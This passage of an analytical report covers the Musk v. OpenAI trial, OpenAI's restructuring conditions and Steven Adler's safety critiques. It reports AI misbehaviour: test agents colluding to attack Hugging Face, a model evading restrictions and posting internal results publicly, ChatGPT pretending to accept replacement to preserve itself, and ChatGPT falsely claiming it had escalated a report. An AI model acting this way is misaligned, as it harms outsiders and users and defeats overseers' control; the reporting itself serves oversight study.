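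Some of her other answers did little to help Musk's case. She said that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. She had also supported Altman's return in November 2023, but she did so because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and be absorbed into Microsoft, so her support is weak evidence that she had confidence in him.

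### What the other witnesses added

Two former directors described their distrust of Altman. Tasha McCauley accused him of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review before launch. Helen Toner said the board's main concerns when it dismissed him were his leadership and his dealings with investors, not ChatGPT's safety. David Schizer, Musk's paid expert on nonprofits, said a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer did not vouch for the facts himself but assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove them.

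OpenAI's main witness on safety was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined its board in August 2024. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He said about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, in teams responsible for guardrails, testing for severe risks, usage policies and investigations.

Kolter and Campbell could both be right. A company can employ many people to make its current products safer while giving up research on systems that do not exist yet, and Campbell left because of the loss of that research. A 2026 headcount also cannot show how OpenAI treated its long-term safety teams in 2024.

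Joshua Achiam, then still at OpenAI, testified that in 2018 Musk had proposed racing toward AGI and had called him a "jackass" when he objected that this was unsafe. Under questioning from Musk's lawyer, Achiam said his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million.

### The verdict

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. His claims had time limits of two to three years, and OpenAI had argued that he knew about and supported its plans for a for-profit arm long before he sued. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

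The verdict rested on timing, so it did not settle any question about safety or whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Even a ruling on the charitable purpose would have shown little about how dangerous the company's models were. The judge had told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to an Associated Press report carried by Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. No court has ruled on whether Campbell was right, but her testimony remains useful as a sworn account of how one employee saw the company change.

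### The restructuring terms a year later

With Musk's claims dismissed, the conditions set by the attorneys general are the main legal protection left for what Ngo, Campbell and the others had defended. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that grew out of the open letter, called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", partly because OpenAI gave up its cap on investors' profits. But it credited the attorneys general with preserving nonprofit control over safety. In a September 2026 update, it rated the company's compliance with 20 conditions. The conditions below bear most directly on safety and the nonprofit's independence.

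| Condition | Rating in September 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Compliant | The nonprofit still holds the special shares that carry these powers |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the company's charter, but the Hugging Face attack raised doubts about how it works in practice |
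| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release | Compliant | The committee has formally requested two delays |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | The deadline was late October 2026 |
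| The company reports publicly each year on progress toward the mission | To be determined | No report so far |

The campaign rated five of the 20 conditions as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It declared no outright breach. The evidence of the two delays comes from Kolter, the committee's chair, who told the court that the company had not resisted them. He said the committee had also delayed other models by asking for more information. His testimony is the best evidence that the nonprofit uses its power, but he did not give enough detail to show whether the nonprofit stopped anything dangerous.

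The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is the strongest evidence on the other side. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test the agents were taking, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning on those tests.

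Not For Private Gain concluded that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. The dates support that view, but they cannot show that directors put profit ahead of the mission, which the condition forbids. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. The campaign acknowledged that models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organizations' systems.

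The update also found a gap between OpenAI's two sets of safety rules. The company's older Preparedness Framework covers models that only its staff use. The narrower Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and EU rules, applies largely to models released to outsiders. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 for violating the newer framework. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing. Brundage had warned his colleagues in 2024 that decisions about internal use would become more important.

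On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI filled the vacant seat on the nonprofit's board by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, calls this the bare minimum, because only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors, Christiano and Kolter, do not also sit on the company's board. The other nine must protect the mission in one role while facing pressure to increase the company's value in the other. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell which of the company's actions Kolter's committee has the right to block.

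## Steven Adler: model testing, competition and harm to users

Steven Adler signed the same court filing as Ngo and Campbell and coauthored Brundage's paper on outside audits. His own writing is mostly about how companies test their models, how they use them internally, and how chatbots respond to people in distress. He had worked on some of these issues at OpenAI, which he joined in December 2020, when it had about 180 employees. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a May 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he first led product safety, then the early deployment of GPT-4, then (with Campbell) the tests for dangerous capabilities, and finally did research on AI agents and AGI readiness.

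### The announcement and the argument about racing

In a post on X on 27 January 2025, Adler called an AGI race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He said that no lab had solved alignment, and that the faster labs raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. He was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to raise a family or retire. He also called his time at OpenAI "a wild ride with lots of chapters" and said he would miss many parts of it.

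Adler's complaint was about the whole industry. He described a "really bad equilibrium" in which, even if one lab truly wants to develop AGI responsibly, others may cut corners to catch up, which pushes every lab to speed up. He hoped labs would be candid about the regulation needed to stop this. The same day, Altman responded to a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by saying it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

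Adler later gave some first-hand evidence of this pressure. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when a rival allowed a use of its AI without a particular guardrail, OpenAI considered that when deciding whether to allow it too. If each company reasoned that it was adding little risk because the product was already available elsewhere, the standard would keep falling. His example concerns rules about content, so it is weaker evidence about how labs would handle catastrophic risks.

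He also recalled that OpenAI had worried about starting a race with GPT-4. It hired a panel of expert forecasters to predict how the public would respond to a splashy or quiet launch. Some of his colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people could use GPT-4 to do harm, while others feared that it would set off a race among competitors, which more safety testing could not prevent, though it could help with misuse.

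### A minimum testing period

In April 2025 Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier models in a piece subtitled "Safety shouldn't put you behind." He reasoned that if every developer had to wait, a careful one wouldn't fall behind by testing properly. He told the law professor Kevin Frazier in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Adler, 2025) that companies were increasingly launching models within days of finishing them, although some worthwhile tests take much longer. He suggested a norm of waiting "at least a few weeks".

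That is close to what some official guidance already recommends. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, reports that the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. It also reports that METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. Giving at least one outside group a few weeks of access was therefore feasible for a major launch.

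The main objection is that a waiting period before release can come too late, because a company can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, while only its own staff are using it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this point three months before Adler's proposal. METR recommended forecasting what a model will be able to do and testing it, at the latest, before staff use it widely.

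Adler largely agrees. He told Frazier that a rule tied to release could lead companies to delay both testing and launch while they kept using the model internally, where the risk would build up. Starting the testing period before wide internal use would address this objection, but it would also slow the companies' own research, so it is a much bigger request than delaying a product by a few weeks.

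### A floor under every developer

Anthropic had popularized the idea of a "race to the top", in which a company that leads on both safety and capability pressures its rivals to become safer. Adler responded in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*. He accepted that competition helps when customers notice a problem and complain. But he noted that Meta had published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's, and argued that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every company acts safely. He also expected a company that was losing badly to take bigger risks. He wanted to add minimum safety practices for all frontier developers, which he called "lifting up the floor". To his knowledge, he wrote, Anthropic had never claimed that a race to the top would be enough.

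Critics say that the cost of meeting minimum rules protects the companies that can afford it. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such expenses could form a "moat" around established companies, though he adds that the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had itself warned California's governor in 2025 that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb the costs of regulation. Kimura's objection has limited force against California's SB 53, whose duties fall on AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but it would be stronger if lawmakers extended those duties to small developers.

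Frazier also warned that if the United States restrained its companies, China could win by spreading cheaper AI around the world. Adler replied that this assumes the United States could otherwise have pushed ahead safely, and that nobody knows how to control AI smarter than people. He thinks it is reasonable for the United States to want to stay ahead, but he doesn't see the competition as a race with a finish line, because a country in second place could still have AI powerful enough to do great damage. He therefore thinks each government has an interest in limiting the other's most dangerous work, and he favors treaties that both can verify. He did not explain how to get either government to sign one, beyond noting that they had found it easier to agree on keeping AI out of nuclear command, where neither had much to gain by cheating.

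OpenAI has since moved toward supporting binding rules. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It had already published a proposal for governing frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized that proposal for specifying preemption, the overriding of state laws, far more fully than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. Adler's floor depends on those details. Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published its own, which included a testing regime modeled on the US aviation regulator.

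### Testing the most capable version

Companies test for dangerous capabilities to learn the worst a model could do, such as helping someone design a biological weapon. The released version is a poor guide to this because the company has trained it to refuse such requests and has not given it special training in the dangerous task. Adler argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that testers should first fine-tune the model, giving it extra training on the task, and then measure how well it does. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the testers did too little to bring out the model's abilities.

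Adler's old team had seen that low test scores could be misleading. He told The Cognitive Revolution that GPT-3.5 sometimes failed a test because it misplaced brackets when formatting its answer, even though it might have been able to do the task itself. A user with simple supporting software could have fixed the error. The team therefore designed its tests so that people could swap in better tools without changing the task.

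According to Adler, OpenAI was the only company that had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of this kind. He called its vision "truly laudable and great". But after reviewing its public reports, he wrote that it was "not clear" that OpenAI was following through. This is weaker than accusing OpenAI of breaking its promise, since the company could have run tests that it did not describe. Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, commented that he had warned in 2022 that the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning. He said colleagues had assured him that they would include it eventually.

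One reader objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet when the company releases it, because outsiders keep building better tools around it. Adler agreed that this was generally true, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialized versions in-house and do not seem to test even those.

OpenAI's openness made it easier to criticize. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which the research group FAR.AI published, reviewed leading companies' safety reports and found OpenAI's evaluations the most transparent, although it found gaps across the industry. Adler credited OpenAI and Anthropic for reporting in 2025 that their newest models, without safeguards, could help people with some scientific training do much more harm with biological or chemical weapons. He thought OpenAI would happily have reached the opposite conclusion if the evidence had allowed it.

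### Flattery, shutdown and a million-word conversation

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and endorse their delusions. The company soon withdrew the update. This tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong is called sycophancy. OpenAI said that several changes, including a new way of using feedback from users, had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to cause it.

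OpenAI had not tested the update for sycophancy. Adler told Frazier that Anthropic had put free tests for it online in 2023, and that running them himself took about an hour and cost perhaps 20 cents. The low price supports his complaint that OpenAI neglected a known risk. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he asked what OpenAI would have learned if it had run the tests. He described his own results as "extremely weird" and concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave". His results suggest that running the tests would not have been enough to fix the sycophancy.

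OpenAI changed its policy within days. It promised to treat problems with a model's personality and behavior as reasons to block a launch, as Willison (2025) noted with approval.

In June 2025 Adler tested whether ChatGPT would put its own survival ahead of a user's safety. Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user* describes how he had ChatGPT play the role of software that people relied on, for example to monitor a scuba diver, help a diabetic manage blood sugar or fly a plane. ChatGPT could either let safer software replace it or only pretend to do so, and in a number of the tests it pretended.

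A model's choice in a fictional scenario does not necessarily show a lasting drive to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes this kind of objection to a different shutdown test, in which researchers gave a chatbot an email explaining that it would be replaced and how it might copy itself to safety. Adler's scenarios also presented the deceptive option to the model. He acknowledged to Frazier that with such experiments "we're always squinting a little bit" to judge how well they match real situations. His test does show that ChatGPT could choose the dangerous option when offered it, which would matter if a company gave it such a job.

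Adler's third study used a real, long-running conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian father of three. Brooks became convinced through it that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with grave implications for the world. He went without food and sleep and wrote to safety officials across North America. Adler read the whole record, nearly a million words, and Wilkins summarizes his findings in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*.

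Adler was most disturbed by what happened when Brooks tried to report the problem. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" for OpenAI to review. When Brooks asked for proof, it replied that it had set off an internal alarm. It could do neither, but the replies were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wondered whether the company had added these abilities since he left.

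He recommended that companies stop chatbots from misleading users about what they can do, and that they staff support teams with people trained to handle such reports. He also said that OpenAI's existing safety tools could easily have flagged the conversation if the company had been using them. One extreme case cannot show how often such delusions happen, but Adler thought they were too common and too similar to be a glitch. Research described in Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* found a partly similar pattern, in which chatbots encourage grand ideas and affection and have no way to slow a conversation down or send the person to someone who can help.

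ChatGPT has improved since then. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London simulated a delusional user in conversations with several chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. A newer ChatGPT model and Anthropic's Claude calmed the conversation, while Grok and Google's Gemini encouraged the delusions. Gemini had helped Brooks see that his beliefs were false in 2025, but he already had doubts when he turned to it, so a chatbot that helps a skeptical user can evidently still fail a convinced one.

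### The erotica essay

On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental-health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler replied two weeks later in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*.

Adler began with an episode from the spring of 2021, when he led product safety. A major customer ran a text-based role-playing game on OpenAI's technology, and one analysis found that more than 30 percent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". Some involved children or violent abductions, and sometimes the AI had introduced the sexual content. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses. Adler wrote that the trouble was users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots, rather than erotica itself, and that this attachment could endanger people with mental-health problems. At the time, OpenAI had no good tools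 for managing this.

Adler asked OpenAI to prove that the risks had fallen before lifting the ban, not to keep it forever. He also asked the company to publish figures on mental-health harms regularly, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety problems. He wrote that he believed OpenAI wanted its products to be safe, but that it had "a record of ignoring well-known risks". He cited the sycophantic update and deaths by suicide after long involvement with chatbots, including one over which a family had sued OpenAI. He also criticized Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic for late or weakened safety commitments.

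The day before, OpenAI had published an estimate of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, and described its progress in reducing the risks. Adler called this a small step, because OpenAI gave no earlier figures for comparison. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes his earlier warning that AI companies "tend to share information that suggests they are on top of" such harms.

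Adler's case is strong on this point. Outside researchers can test a chatbot on invented users, as the New York and London team did, but only OpenAI can see how many real users are in trouble and whether the number is falling. Altman had claimed an improvement over time, which OpenAI cannot demonstrate with a single set of figures.

### AI used inside the company

AI companies use unreleased models for sensitive work such as writing security code. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (April 2025), Adler judged from public documents that they mostly did not monitor this use, and he compared them to laboratories that study new pathogens. A car company can test a prototype on its own grounds without endangering outsiders, but a pathogen may escape. An AI might also escape if it helps write the code meant to contain it.

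At a minimum, he wanted companies to log all internal use of their frontier models, analyze the logs for signs of misbehavior and follow up on what they found. He expected that they would soon also need systems that could step in while the AI was still working. In February 2026, OpenAI's monitoring of internal use still checked behavior only afterward, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex revealed.

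Five months later OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described what happened when staff used a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task. In one case it posted results on a public website, although it had been told to share them only inside the company. OpenAI's tests had not caught this kind of behavior in advance.

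OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and it judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. The replays were few, OpenAI graded them itself, and the model did not always misbehave the same way twice. Still, OpenAI had found the problem by monitoring internal use and responded with the stronger kind of control that Adler had called for.

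The intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed the same month, was much worse. The models were still in testing when they broke into another company, so they harmed outsiders before any release, as Adler had warned could happen. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had trained models for months with access to a shared message board, and noticed only after the attack. Adler's post had focused on AI doing useful work for staff, but the attack showed that training and testing need the same monitoring.

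OpenAI accepted as much in August, when it asked California to require monitoring while companies train and evaluate new models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's own stricter controls had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Because of such expense and delays, Adler doubts that companies will do enough voluntarily. He had told Frazier that no AI company would choose its present safety practices if it had no competitors close behind.

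OpenAI has nevertheless accepted some delays. In August 2026, it paused part of its internal work on a forthcoming model, Astra, until it had better security, because the model had reached a threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Constantin reported that OpenAI later shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's own safety tests. That decision is the best evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Adler's argument, because OpenAI held the model back despite competition. However, it was acting under its own rules, and no law would have stopped it from launching the model.
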